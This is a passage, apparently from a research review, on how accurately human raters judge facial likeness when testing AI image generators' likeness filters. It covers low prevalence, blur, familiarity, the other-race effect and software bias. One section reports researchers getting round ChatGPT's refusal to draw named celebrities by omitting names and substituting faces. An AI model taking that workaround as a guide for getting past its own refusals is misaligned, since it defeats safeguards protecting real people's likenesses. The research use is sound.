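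In a longer version of the Kent test, only 20 of the 220 pairs showed different people, and Fysh and Bindemann told the 50 students in advance that such pairs would be less common. Between the first and last quarters of the session, accuracy on different-person pairs fell from 74% to 57%, while accuracy on same-person pairs rose from 71% to 82%. The students had become more willing to judge that two faces showed the same person, but their ability to tell faces apart, measured by d′, did not reliably change. Either the length of the session or the rarity of different-person pairs could have caused this shift.

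Other researchers have varied only how rare different-person pairs are. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that people in Papesh and Goldinger (2014) missed 25% of these pairs when they made up half of the total, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. In Scientific American's *How Hard Is It to Catch a Fake Passport?*, Papesh explains that people become less willing to report something they seldom see. *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* lists two studies that did not find the effect.

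Impostors are rare at passport desks, so officers see few pairs that do not match. In many tests of likeness filters, matches are rare instead, because few outputs show the person. There is less evidence about rare matches, but it suggests the same effect. In *You shall not pass*, participants made more errors on whichever kind of pair made up 20% of the total. If raters of generated images behave the same way, those who seldom see a likeness will become stricter and miss more of them. This is an extrapolation, since the rare pairs in these experiments made up roughly 10% or 20% of the total, while OpenAI's figure for the launch version of DALL·E 3 was 0.7%.

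A rater who misses many likenesses can still report too many, because she also accepts false ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 outputs show a certain woman. A rater who correctly judges 66% of the outputs that show the woman and 66% of those that do not, the Kent average, finds about 7 of the 10 but also accepts about 337 of the other 990. She reports that 34% of the outputs show the woman. A stricter rater with the same d′, who rejects 95% of the other faces, finds only 2 of the 10 and accepts about 50 others. She reports about 5%, five times the true figure of 1%.

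Actual raters would probably accept fewer wrong faces than this, because most outputs look nothing like the woman, whereas Fysh and Bindemann chose their different-person pairs to look alike. If raters wrongly accept fewer faces than they wrongly reject, the reported figure will be too low. An evaluator would need to know how many near-doubles of her the generator produces to tell whether the figure is too high or too low.

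The way the evaluator selects images can also affect how strict raters are. If software first picks out probable likenesses and people check only those, as OpenAI may have done for DALL·E 3, likenesses are common among the images raters see. Rarity is then less likely to make raters too strict, and they may even become too lenient.

### Small and blurred faces

A face in the background of a generated scene may be only a few dozen pixels wide. Merino and colleagues tested how small a face can get before people are unable to match it. They used police mugshots of Black and white men and measured size as the number of pixels between the pupils. They kept one picture in each pair sharp, at about 100 pixels, and reduced the other to 30, 20, 15, 10 or 5 pixels before enlarging it, which left it blurred.

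One hundred untrained university students and employees judged 320 pairs. They had up to 15 seconds for each and could answer "no", "probably not", "unsure", "probably yes" or "yes". The researchers chose hard pairs, which were same-person pairs with low ArcFace similarity scores and different-person pairs with high ones. They then ran ArcFace on the blurred versions, using a threshold at which about one in 10,000 different-person pairs would normally pass as a match.

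| Pixels between the pupils | People, same-person pairs | People, different-person pairs | People, all pairs | ArcFace, same-person pairs | ArcFace, different-person pairs | ArcFace, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 66.2% | 100% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.3% | 63.5% | 63.5% | 100% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 54.3% | 62.5% | 58.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 44.0% | 57.4% | 50.7% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
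| 5 | 29.0% | 42.7% | 35.9% | 18.8% | 34.4% | 26.6% |

ArcFace was far more accurate than people down to 10 pixels, even on pairs the researchers had chosen to be hard for it. At 5 pixels it failed, accepting as matches 21 of the 32 different-person pairs and only 6 of the 32 same-person pairs. ArcFace's percentages for each kind of pair are based on only 32 pairs, so 93.8% means two errors, and the small differences between the larger sizes mean little.

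Merino and colleagues describe human accuracy at 10 and 5 pixels as "at or below chance". That needs some correction, because chance is 50% only for people who have to choose. These participants could answer "unsure", which did not count as correct, and the researchers also recorded timeouts as "unsure".

Merino and colleagues scored certainty by giving one point for a definite answer, half a point for a "probably" and nothing for "unsure". The average at 5 pixels was 70.7%, so at most 29.3% of the answers were "unsure". The other answers were therefore right at most 51% of the time (35.9 ÷ 70.7), which is no better than guessing. At 10 pixels the same calculation gives at most 66%, so participants may still have seen something useful.

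Between the largest and smallest faces, participants' accuracy fell by almost half, but their average certainty fell only from 79.3% to 70.7%. An evaluator who discarded every "unsure" label would therefore keep most of the unreliable ones. Blur also reduced accuracy more for same-person pairs, as Fysh and Bindemann's review would predict. In a filter test, raters would tend to miss likenesses in blurred images, which would make the filter look better than it was. Evaluators could use the distance between the pupils to identify small faces and report results for them separately.

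### Photographs and generated faces

A rater who compares a generated picture with one photograph of a stranger does much the same task as the participants in these experiments. The two pictures usually differ in lighting, pose, expression and hair, so the tests with varied photographs, on which people average 66% to 75%, are better guides to the rater's accuracy than the original Glasgow test. Tests with long sessions and no feedback also resemble raters' working conditions. The blurred mugshots are a fair comparison for crowd scenes, wide shots and compressed video, but not for the sharp portraits that generators usually produce.

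The selection of faces is less realistic. The short Kent test shows only white people, and the Models test shows only men. In most tests, half of the pairs match and the other half are lookalikes. Sorting ordinary outputs should be easier, unless a method leaves many near-doubles, as an incomplete attempt to unlearn a celebrity's face might.

Another difference, which is harder to correct for, is that every face in the standard tests belongs to a real person, while a generated face may resemble somebody only in part. The nearest evidence comes from morphs, pictures that blend two people's faces. Robertson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants compared a genuine photograph with a passport picture that was half the same person and half somebody else. Participants accepted 68% of these blends as a match when they had not been told about morphs, and 21% after the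 researchers had warned them and described signs such as the ghostly outline of a second face. Warned participants may have been looking for traces of editing instead of judging whose face it was.

Robertson and colleagues first asked people to pick out digitally altered faces without telling them what to look for. Participants found 48% of the morphs and wrongly picked about a quarter of the genuine photographs. Their scores on the Models test did not predict how well they did. Evaluators who need to know both whether a picture is fake and whom it shows should therefore test raters on each task separately.

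## What changes when the rater knows the face?

Nearly all the participants in those experiments were judging strangers. People make far fewer mistakes with a familiar face, meaning one they have learned from many varied encounters in person or through the media. *More than a sum of parts* describes an experiment in which participants matched face photographs to poor-quality security footage. Those who personally knew the people in the footage were right about 90% of the time, and the others did significantly worse with the same images.

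An evaluator might therefore prefer raters who know the people in question. These raters avoid the most common mistake strangers make, but they accept some wrong faces. They are also harder to find than evaluators tend to assume, even when those people are celebrities.

### Forty photographs of two women

In *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) gave 20 British students a shuffled deck of 40 black-and-white photographs from the web and asked them to make a separate pile for each person, with as many piles as they liked. The deck showed only two women, both Dutch celebrities unknown in Britain. The students made a median of 7.5 piles, with a range from 3 to 16, and none sorted the deck correctly. Twenty Dutch volunteers who were familiar with both women then sorted the same cards. They made a median of two piles, and almost all of them made no mistakes.

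The British students mostly erred by splitting photos of one woman into several piles. On average, each student put the two women in the same pile less than once. The Kent test produced no such imbalance, probably because its different-person pairs were lookalikes, whereas Jenkins and colleagues chose celebrities who were famous in one country and unknown in the other. If most faces in a set look nothing like the target, strangers typically err by rejecting real photos of the target.

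Andrews and Burton (2013), in *The Role of Within-Person Variability in Forming Stable Face Representations*, also found that people sorted such photographs into 7.5 identities when nobody told them how many to expect. But *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance* reports that strangers sorted almost perfectly once they knew there were only two people. They could evidently see enough resemblance to group the pictures, but without the number, they took a change of lighting or hairstyle as a sign of a different person. Evaluators cannot tell raters how many outputs show the woman, because that is what they are trying to find out.

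### Learning how one face varies

A photograph of a face also records the light, the camera, the expression and the person's age that day. A stranger with one reference photograph cannot tell which differences between two pictures come from when and how they were taken and which come from the face itself. Someone who knows the person has seen them tired, laughing and badly lit, and has learned how much their appearance can change. Jenkins and colleagues define familiarity as understanding all the ways in which a particular face can vary.

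According to *Multiple images captured from a single encounter do not promote face learning*, learning one face helps only slightly with learning another, because each person's appearance varies in its own way. This may partly explain why Sydney's passport officers, who had seen many faces but few of them often, did not become more accurate with years of service.

Some psychologists instead attribute recognition to people's sensitivity to how the features are arranged. *Identity in the spotlight* describes both accounts without choosing between them. The card-sorting results fit learned variation better, since British and Dutch participants saw the same arrangements of eyes, noses and mouths and differed mainly in how well they already knew the faces.

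If people learn a face as a range of appearances, they should have trouble recognizing it outside that range. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that a coworker might recognize someone's adult face but not a childhood photograph, while an old school friend might do the reverse. *What happens to our representation of identity as familiar faces age?* points out that celebrities are a partial exception, because an image search for Paul McCartney returns pictures of him both young and old. People know their acquaintances mainly by their current appearance. If a fake uses a ten-year-old photograph of a woman, coworkers who met her last year may be the wrong people to ask whether it looks like her.

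Raters who start out not knowing a face can also become familiar with it as they work. In Andrews and Burton's experiment, people who had sorted photographs of two individuals later matched those individuals more accurately than new faces. A rater who labels several hundred pictures of one person will probably improve, so their last labels may be more reliable than their first. How much they learn depends on how varied the pictures are, because people learn little from many images of a single encounter, such as frames from one video. If most of the pictures are synthetic, the rater may also learn the generator's version of the face instead of the real one.

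### Familiar viewers are more tolerant

Jenkins and colleagues also asked 20 students to rate 480 photographs of 40 celebrities for likeness, from 1 (extremely poor) to 7 (extremely good). The celebrity's name stayed on the screen, and students skipped anyone they did not know. Although all the photographs were real, every celebrity had better and worse likenesses among their 12.

Celebrities whom more students knew received higher average ratings from the students who knew them, with a correlation of 0.95. Jenkins and colleagues infer that people accept a wider range of images as they get to know a face better. This fits the card-sorting results, but the correlation alone does not prove it, since the most famous people may also have the most polished publicity photographs.

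Their example of the practical problem is the British passport application. In many cases, somebody who has known the applicant for at least two years must certify that the photograph is a true likeness. The rule sensibly excludes strangers, but Jenkins and colleagues point out that nearly any photograph of the applicant will look like a good likeness to someone who knows them. An evaluator who asks a woman's friends to certify generated pictures of her could have the same problem.

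Strangers cannot judge likeness in this sense. *Not the norm* describes the judgment as a comparison between a picture and the viewer's memory of the person, which a stranger does not have. When crowdworkers rate an obscure person's portrait against a photograph, as some presumably did in the NAMESAKES study, they are rating how similar the two pictures look. Even people who know a celebrity's face disagree about which photographs are good likenesses, partly because they have seen different films.

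### Thinking that everyone can see it

People who know a face also tend to think others will find it easy to match. In *Viewers base estimates of face matching accuracy on their own familiarity*, Ritchie, Smith and colleagues (2015) showed 30 British and 30 Australian participants pairs of photographs of minor celebrities from both countries. Participants decided whether each pair showed one person or two, then estimated how many out of 100 other people would get it right. Because each face was familiar in one country and unfamiliar in the other, differences in difficulty between the faces could not explain the results.

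British and Australian participants were both better at telling faces apart when the celebrities were from their own country. British participants' d′, a measure of this ability, was 2.15 for British faces and 1.35 for Australian ones. Australian participants' d′ was 2.32 for Australian faces and 1.15 for British ones. For a rater with no bias toward either answer, a d′ of 2.32 corresponds to about 88% correct, and 1.15 to about 72%.

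The predictions were less consistent:

- In the first experiment, participants who had to imagine passport controllers expected them to do better on the faces that the participants themselves knew. Those who had to imagine students in Germany showed no such bias. Participants may have pictured passport controllers from their own country, who would know the same celebrities.
- The second experiment, with 20 British participants, therefore specified passport controllers in Germany. The bias appeared for them and also for German students. Ritchie and colleagues could not explain why the predictions for German students had changed.
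- In the third, 18 younger and 18 older people judged celebrities from both generations and made predictions about "the general public". Both groups expected the public to do better with the celebrities they knew themselves. This is weaker evidence of a mistake, since part of the public would know those faces too.
- The fourth used staff at the universities of Aberdeen and Glasgow, whom the general public "around Europe" would not know. Participants in Aberdeen showed a clear bias toward their own staff. The effect in Glasgow narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), and participants in Kent, who knew nobody, showed no significant difference.

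The experiments were small, but most of their results show that people expect faces they know to be easier for others too. They don't establish how many percentage points too high those expectations are. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that people judge difficulty by their own effort, so if a match feels effortless, they assume it is easy for anyone. People seldom have this assumption corrected in everyday life, because someone who fails to recognize a stranger on a second meeting usually never finds out.

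Someone who designs an evaluation around celebrities she knows can underestimate how hard the task is for raters who don't know them. Suppose she chooses 50 actors and politicians and immediately recognizes everybody in the generated pictures. She concludes that labeling will be trivial, so she hires fewer raters and doesn't test them first. A trial run with colleagues of her own age and nationality goes well because they know the same faces. She then sends the pictures to crowdworkers, some of whom have never seen half of these people, and she has no reason to suspect that their labels are worse than her colleagues' were. An easy precaution would be to try the task herself with celebrities from a country whose television she has never watched.

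### Real or generated, with the name supplied

*AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show that familiarity hardly helps people tell generated faces from real ones. The researchers gave ChatGPT, which used DALL·E to make images, photographs of 100 internationally famous people, mostly Hollywood actors, and asked for new pictures of the same person in a different pose. They left out the names because ChatGPT refused to draw named celebrities. When it still refused, apparently because it recognized the face, they used a different celebrity.

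Participants then had to tell real photographs from generated images. The first experiment used invented people for comparison, and the other three used the celebrities. After each answer about a celebrity, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they had known the face beforehand. The last two columns of the table contain estimates from the researchers' statistical model, and the arrows run from the least to the most familiar faces.

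| What participants saw | Participants | Correct overall | Expected from random answers | Correct when all images were real | Correct when one was generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image of an unknown or invented person | 110 | 43% | 50% | 62% | 20% |
| One image of a celebrity | 115 | 52% | 50% | 59% → 79% | 34% → 29% |
| The same image between two photographs labeled as real | 127 | 58% | 50% | 55% → 69% | 55% → 57% |
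| The same three images without labels, of which one or none was generated | 120 | 41% | 25% | 44% → 55% | 22% → 31% |

When people judged a single celebrity image, familiarity with the face mainly made them more likely to answer "real photo". This raised their accuracy on real photographs and lowered it slightly on images that were not real. With the two kinds of image weighted equally, accuracy rose from about 47% for the least familiar faces to 54% for the most familiar.

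Labeled photographs of the celebrity considerably improved detection of the generated images, but familiarity added almost nothing further. In the last experiment, participants did better than random guessing, but always choosing "all images are real photos" would have scored 50%, because half of the sets contained no generated image. The rise from 44% to 55% in that experiment is also doubtful, because Kramer and colleagues separately report an odds ratio of 0.99 per point of familiarity for those sets, which would mean practically no change.

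None of the four experiments tested identity. Participants answered questions of the form "is this a real photo or a computer-generated image of Paul Rudd?", so they already had the name and never had to decide whether the face was his. An evaluator who cites this study as a reason not to recruit people who know the face would confuse two of the questions that the first section separated.

The study offers indirect evidence about likeness. People who knew a celebrity very well judged about 71% of the generated images to be real photographs. Anyone who thought the face was wrong had a good reason to answer "computer-generated", so many of the images were probably convincing likenesses. But viewers who see a name above a picture may not question whose face it is, and only a test that asked them whose face they saw could confirm the likeness.

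### Fame is local

Evaluators often use celebrities because they expect raters to know them. Kolanović and Stantić (2026), in *Globally famous, locally recognized*, tested how well that assumption holds in another country. They gave 221 Croatian adults a test of 55 famous faces designed for American college students. Participants saw each face in black and white, without context, and typed a name or some other identifying detail. They then marked the people they knew on a list of the names.

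The 111 students knew an average of 41.6 of the test's 55 celebrities, but individual totals ranged from 11 to 55. The 110 older adults, whose average age was 47, knew more, 45.1 on average, probably because the test is about 15 years old and its celebrities were most prominent then.

Participants did not always recognize the faces of people they said they knew. Students identified 79% of these faces and older adults 75%. In both groups, a typical participant recognized about 33 or 34 of the 55 faces, or roughly 60%. One student identified only 15% of the people he or she knew. A screening question such as "Do you know who this actor is?" would not exclude such a rater.

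Kolanović and Stantić conclude that the test works in Croatia, and they are right for their purpose, which is to find people with prosopagnosia, a severe difficulty in recognizing faces. They score each participant only on the celebrities that participant knows. Evaluators rarely record which faces a rater knows, so they usually cannot make the same correction.

Croatia also gets a lot of American film and television. Elsewhere, people are less likely to recognize celebrities from another country. *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments* (Ali and Chien, 2025) repeated the card-sorting experiment with people recruited mainly from universities around Taichung, Taiwan. All 24 Taiwanese participants knew the pop star Jay Chou. None of the 25 Pakistani participants recognized him, although they were in Taiwan at the time. No Taiwanese participant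 recognized either of the two Pakistani celebrities in the study, whom 23 of the 25 Pakistanis knew.

| Participants | Piles for two Taiwanese celebrities | Piles for two Pakistani celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| Pakistani | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| From other countries | 4.9 | 5.7 |

The Taiwanese and Pakistani participants always sorted the unfamiliar faces first, so practice may explain part of their improvement on the second deck. It probably does not explain all of it, because the international group made about five or six piles for both decks, even though half of them started with one deck and half with the other. Ali and Chien also excluded five people who knew neither celebrity from their own country, so nationality alone does not reliably predict whom a rater will recognize.

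People can also know a name well without knowing the face. *Exploring Face Perception Efficiency in Patients with Lacunar Stroke* (Lin, Ho and Chien, 2025) includes the Japanese novelist Haruki Murakami among the unfamiliar faces for a similar task in Taiwan. His books have appeared in more than 50 languages, but most Taiwanese people do not know what he looks like. An evaluator who ranked people by book sales or name searches would count him as famous.

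In a worldwide panel of crowdworkers, therefore, some raters know a given face and others do not, and the proportion changes from one celebrity to the next. If three raters each had an independent 60% chance of recognizing any face, as the Croatian average would suggest, at least two of them would recognize it in only about 65% of cases. In practice recognition would vary more between faces, with nearly everyone recognizing a US president and hardly anyone recognizing a Pakistani television actor. Raters who see the name or a reference photograph have an easier task than the Croatian participants did, but those who do not know the face still have to match photographs of a stranger. Asking after each label whether the rater already knew the face would at least let the evaluator report the two groups separately.

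### Likenesses and near misses

The mistakes to expect depend on the rater and on whether the picture is a faithful likeness of the person or a near miss, which shows someone else who looks very similar.

| | Faithful likeness | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater knows the person** | Few errors, mostly with ages or styles the rater has never seen | Some false acceptances, especially if the hair and clothing fit |
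| **Rater does not** | Many false rejections if the pictures vary | Many false acceptances, and more from lenient raters |

The evidence is strongest for faithful likenesses, because the card-sorting experiments tested them directly with real photographs in several countries. For strangers and near misses, the best evidence comes from the Kent test, which uses pairs of lookalikes.

People can mistake a lookalike for someone whose face they know. *The first comprehensive case study of early-emerging prosopometamorphopsia*, about a man to whom faces look distorted, includes a comparison group's results on the Doppelganger Test. Participants read a celebrity's name and chose between a photograph of the celebrity and one of a lookalike. For celebrities they knew, the comparison group chose correctly 78.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A rater who sees the lookalike alone has a different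 task and might do better or worse, but the result is a reason not to treat a fan's "yes" as proof.

Features other than the face may contribute to such mistakes. In *A descriptive study on misidentifications of a person as a familiar person*, people described occasions when they had mistaken a person for someone they knew. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated the similarity of the two faces at 1.62, compared with 2.49 for hairstyle, 2.38 for build and 2.25 for clothing. These ratings come from memories of everyday encounters rather than careful inspection of a picture, but raters could similarly accept a generated image of a singer with the wrong face if the hair and stage costume are right.

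Tolerance helped the colleagues in the earlier example recognize the woman in the nudified picture, but it would also lead an actor's fans to accept a detective who resembles him by chance. The actor's brother, who knew the face better than any fan, rejected the likeness, but research has not established whether closer acquaintance generally has that effect. Kramer and colleagues cite studies in which people noticed small alterations to faces they knew, and others in which familiarity did not make them more sensitive to such changes and may have made them less so. Evaluators who rely on friends or fans should therefore include photographs of known lookalikes and count how many the raters accept.

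## Are raters' errors spread evenly across demographic groups?

People tend to recognize and match faces of their own racial group more accurately than those of other groups, a pattern psychologists call the other-race effect. If most of an evaluator's raters come from one group, their labels will probably be less accurate for people outside it. A comparison of how well a filter protects each group would then partly reflect the raters' uneven accuracy.

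*Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined results from 39 articles, covering nearly 5,000 participants. In a typical experiment, people studied a series of faces for about three seconds each and, a couple of minutes later, had to pick them out from among new ones. Their odds of correctly recognizing a studied face were 1.4 times as high if it belonged to their own racial group, and their odds of falsely recognizing a new face were 1.56 times as high if it belonged to another. With that second ratio, someone who falsely recognized 20% of new faces from their own group would falsely recognize about 28% from another.

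Participants were better at telling studied faces from new ones when the faces belonged to their own group, by 0.82 standard deviations. They were also slightly more willing to say they had seen a face before when it belonged to another group, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Lee and Penrod repeated the analysis in 2022 with 234 studies and 24,937 participants and found an effect of similar size, according to Töredi, Mansour and colleagues in *The Impact of Minority Status on the Cross-Race Effect*.

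Most of these experiments tested memory, while a rater usually has both pictures on the screen. In 72% of the studies that Meissner and Brigham coded, the test also reused the photographs that participants had studied, so they could succeed by remembering a picture instead of a face. Face-matching experiments are closer to a rater's work, and their results are more mixed.

### Matching faces across groups

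An experimenter can separate the effect of the rater's group from the difficulty of the photographs only by showing the same pairs to people from both groups. Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022) did this in *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, where 70 Asian and 70 white participants judged pairs of Asian, Black and white faces.

| Faces | Participants | Same-person pairs accepted as a match | Different-person pairs accepted as a match |
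|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | Asian | 68% | 25% |
| Asian | White | 58% | 37% |
| White | White | 74% | 21% |
| White | Asian | 69% | 25% |
| Black | White | 69% | 21% |
| Black | Asian | 66% | 24% |

White participants were right about 76.5% of the white pairs and 60.5% of the Asian pairs, a gap of 16 percentage points. Part of that gap may come from the photographs, because Asian participants did no better on the Asian pairs (71.5%) than on the white pairs (72%). It is fairer to compare the two groups on the same Asian pairs, where Asian participants led by 11 points. On the white pairs, white participants led by about 4.5 points.

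White participants had more trouble telling the Asian faces apart, so they made both more false matches and more missed matches. Greater leniency doesn't explain these errors, because both groups of participants accepted between 45% and 47.4% of pairs as a match, whichever faces they saw. Stricter instructions would reduce false matches but increase missed ones.

Kokje, Bindemann and Megreya (2018), in *Cross-race correlations in the abilities to match unfamiliar faces*, tested 40 white participants at the University of Kent and 34 Arab participants at Menoufia University in Egypt. The study used easy photographs like those in the original Glasgow test. Participants correctly judged 87.5% of pairs from their own group and 82.7% of pairs from the other. Same-person and different-person pairs both contributed to the difference, but the effect was stronger for different-person pairs.

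In a second experiment, about 30 people from each group looked for a target among ten faces, and here the two groups made different mistakes. When the target was absent, white participants picked a wrong face more often if the faces were Arab than if they were white. Arab participants did not pick wrong faces more often when the faces were white, but they missed more white targets when the target was present. White raters who behaved like this would report too many likenesses of Arab people, and Arab raters would report too few likenesses of white people. At least part of this looks like a difference in how much resemblance people require before they declare a match, which instructions might reduce.

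Other matching studies found the effect in only one group. In *Investigating the other race effect* (2023), 100 white and 95 Black UK residents rated how likely it was that pairs of web photographs showed the same person. The researchers scored each participant on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating same-person pairs from different-person pairs. Black participants scored 0.87 with Black faces and 0.83 with white ones, while white participants scored 0.81 with both. The paper also describes an experiment by Havard in which Asian participants showed the effect only on same-person pairs and white participants only on different-person pairs.

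The other-race effect is also smaller than some other problems raters face. In *Individual differences in emotion regulation and face recognition*, a study with four face-matching tasks, participants accepted 90.5% of same-person pairs from their own group and 83.7% from another group when the photographs were taken on the same day. When the photographs were taken months apart, the figures fell to 76.1% and 70.6%. The time between photographs reduced accuracy about twice as much as the change of group. Every participant in that comparison saw both sets of faces, so differences between the sets could account for some of the group gap.

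### Experience or motivation

Psychologists disagree about why people make more errors with faces from other demographic groups. The contact explanation is that people learn which facial differences matter from the faces they see most, so they have less practice with other groups. If so, an evaluator would need raters who have experience with the groups being judged. The motivation explanation is that people tend to see a stranger from another group as a member of that group and don't look for what distinguishes the individual. In that case, better pay or instructions might help.

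Several findings support the idea that contact with people of another race improves recognition of their faces. Meissner and Brigham describe an experiment in which white basketball fans, who follow a sport where most professional players are Black, recognized Black faces better than white non-fans did. In *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception*, white participants from a highly diverse city did about as well as East Asian participants on a memory test with Chinese faces, though they still did better with white faces. Wang and colleagues found that Asian participants who had spent longer in the UK showed a smaller other-race effect on a matching task, but found no such relationship when the same people sorted photographs into piles.

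However, in Meissner and Brigham's analysis, self-reported contact explains only about 2% of the variation between people in the other-race effect, and Töredi and colleagues note that later reviews found a similarly weak relationship. The relationship may look weak because self-reports are too crude a measure of contact. The timing of contact may also matter. *Investigating the other race effect* cites evidence that contact in childhood helps more than contact in adulthood. If so, where raters live now is weak evidence of how well they judge other-race faces.

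The evidence for motivation includes a 2007 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues. All the faces were of the same race, but participants showed a similar bias when the researchers assigned each face to the participants' own social group or another one. Two later teams failed to replicate this kind of result. Racial attitudes might affect how hard people try, but in their analysis, Meissner and Brigham found no measurable relationship between these attitudes and memory for other-race faces. People with more positive attitudes did report more contact with people of other races.

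Wang and colleagues argue against motivation as the explanation for the own-group advantage because participants did not consistently spend more time on their own group's faces. Asian participants spent less time on Asian pairs than on white ones. But time is a weak measure of effort, since people may need less of it for faces they find easy. A better argument is that participants who did well with their own group's faces also tended to do well with others, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.62, which suggests that people use much the same process for both. The correlations cannot exclude motivation altogether, because a generally conscientious participant would also do well on both.

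White participants usually show a larger other-race effect than other participants. In Meissner and Brigham's analysis, the increase in false recognitions of other-race faces was 0.62 standard deviations for white participants and 0.15 for Black participants. Töredi and colleagues suggest that people in a minority see many majority faces and have strong social reasons to tell them apart. Explanations based on exposure and on motivation therefore both predict the difference, so it is poor evidence for choosing between them. In the 2023 UK study, however, only the Black participants showed an effect.

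On balance, the evidence supports contact more consistently than motivation, although nobody has shown that contact accounts for most of the effect. Offering raters a bonus for accuracy may make their work more careful, but it may not close the gap.

### Age and sex

People also tend to recognize faces of their own age group and sex more accurately. *The combined influence of the own-age, -gender, and -ethnicity biases* reviews these effects alongside the other-race effect, and researchers disagree about whether they are additive. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* describes the other-race effect as more robust than the sex effect. The age effect may depend more on attention than the other-race effect does. In a 2019 experiment by Proietti and colleagues, directing people to cues about identity reduced the advantage for their own age group but not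 the one for their own race.

The experiments also leave some combinations of race and sex untested. Kokje and colleagues used only men's faces because they could not find suitable photographs of Arab women, many of whom wear headscarves. The study of human–AI teaming used faces from the same collections. Neither study gives a figure for how accurately white raters match Arab women's faces, which an evaluator might need when testing a nudifying app, for instance.

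### Differences between individual raters

Raters from the same group differ from one another much more than the groups differ on average. In Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, scores on same-person pairs from the participant's own group ranged from 56% to 100% among Arab participants and from 60% to 100% among white participants. The average difference between own-race and other-race pairs was only 4.8 points.

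A participant one standard deviation above average on other-race faces scored about 92%, higher than the average participant scored on own-race faces. People who were more accurate on own-race faces also tended to be more accurate on other-race faces, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.75. Super-recognizers keep an advantage on other-race faces too (Robertson et al., 2019, *Super recognisers show an advantage for other race*). A skilled rater from another group is therefore usually a better choice than a poor rater from the target's own group.

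Group differences still matter when an evaluator averages over many raters. Individual scores on other-race faces had a standard deviation of 8.9 points. The average score of 25 randomly chosen raters would typically be about 1.8 points from the true average (8.9 ÷ √25), because high and low scores largely cancel out. But if all 25 raters came from the same group, the 4.8-point difference between own-race and other-race faces would remain.

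### Does software avoid the problem?

Replacing raters with face recognition software would remove the other-race effect only if the software were equally accurate for every group. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in 2019 that most of the algorithms it had tested were more accurate for some groups than for others. Differences between algorithms now matter at least as much as differences between groups.

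NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes tests in which software searches for a person in a gallery of photographs. A false positive occurs if the software returns somebody when the person is not there. One algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. Another algorithm's rate was never more than three times its rate for Eastern European women.

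NIST points out that those ratios partly reflect who was in the gallery. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and a larger group offers more chances of a false match. If nearly all false matches occur within a group, dividing each rate by the group's size gives a rough rate per comparison. The 200-fold difference then shrinks to about 60-fold, while the 19-fold difference grows to about 50-fold. The first algorithm would then be about as bad at telling East Asian women from one another as it is with West African women, although the published ratios differ about tenfold.

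Evaluators of likeness filters more often compare one output with one reference photograph. NIST also tests this task, and its *FRTE Demographics* page attributes missed matches and false matches to different causes. Software often misses a true match because of poor photography, such as underexposure of dark skin. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, because an algorithm may generally score different people from one group as more similar to each other than different people from another group. Developers can cause this by training on too few faces from a group. A single threshold is then stricter for some groups than for others, so an evaluator who uses ArcFace with one threshold for everybody should check it on real photographs from each group.

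Face recognition software can be accurate on average and still be less accurate for some demographic groups on hard images. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian benchmark, reports nearly perfect recognition for every group on easy and medium images. On hard images, the software was most accurate for people who described themselves as white, less accurate for those who described themselves as black or *parda* (mixed-race), and least accurate for the "yellow" (East Asian) and indigenous groups.

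Unbalanced training data does not always produce a measurable gap. *Investigating the other race effect* tested a neural network whose training set was 84.7% white and found no significant difference in its performance on Black and white faces. But the test included only 20 people of each race, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

Software trained to imitate human judgments can reproduce raters' biases. *AlignFace* (2026) is a measure of facial similarity trained on people's ratings. White and Asian participants showed an own-group bias in their ratings, and the measure agreed better with people's judgments of their own group than of the other. The developers suggest that they may have had too few other-group faces for training. Such a tool could help predict what a particular audience will see, but it is not an independent check on that audience's judgments.

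### Who decides which group a face belongs to?

An evaluator has to sort people into groups before comparing them. NIST has no records of ethnicity for its photographs, so it uses country of birth instead and leaves out countries such as France, the UK and the US, where recent migration from other continents is common. About 0.2% of the people in the gallery have photographs with conflicting entries for sex, either because they changed what they reported or because somebody made a typing error.

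With generated faces, there may be no real person who can state their race. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) gave 19 raters 300 faces from eight image generators, 50 for each of six racial categories, and asked for their first impression of each face's race. The raters chose the category named in the prompt for 97% of the Black faces, 96% of the Asian faces and 89% of the white faces. They called Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and called Latino faces Latino and Middle Eastern about equally often.

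These percentages measure agreement with the prompt, which can differ from accuracy. If a prompt asked for a Middle Eastern man and the generated face looked Indian, the raters who called it Indian described the picture correctly. Wei and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably separate Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces by appearance, and they combine them as "Others". That is reasonable for their audit, but an evaluation that used the same category could not detect differences among those groups. The Arab men in Kokje and colleagues' experiments would presumably be counted as "Others" too.

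In tests of likeness filters, the evaluator usually knows which real person a prompt targeted and can use that person's own description of their race, as the Brazilian benchmark does, instead of guessing from the output. But self-described race does not always match how strangers see someone, and the other-race effect depends on the rater's experience with similar-looking faces. An evaluator who wants to study both protection and rater error may need to record both self-described and perceived race.

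### How a pool of raters can create or hide a gap

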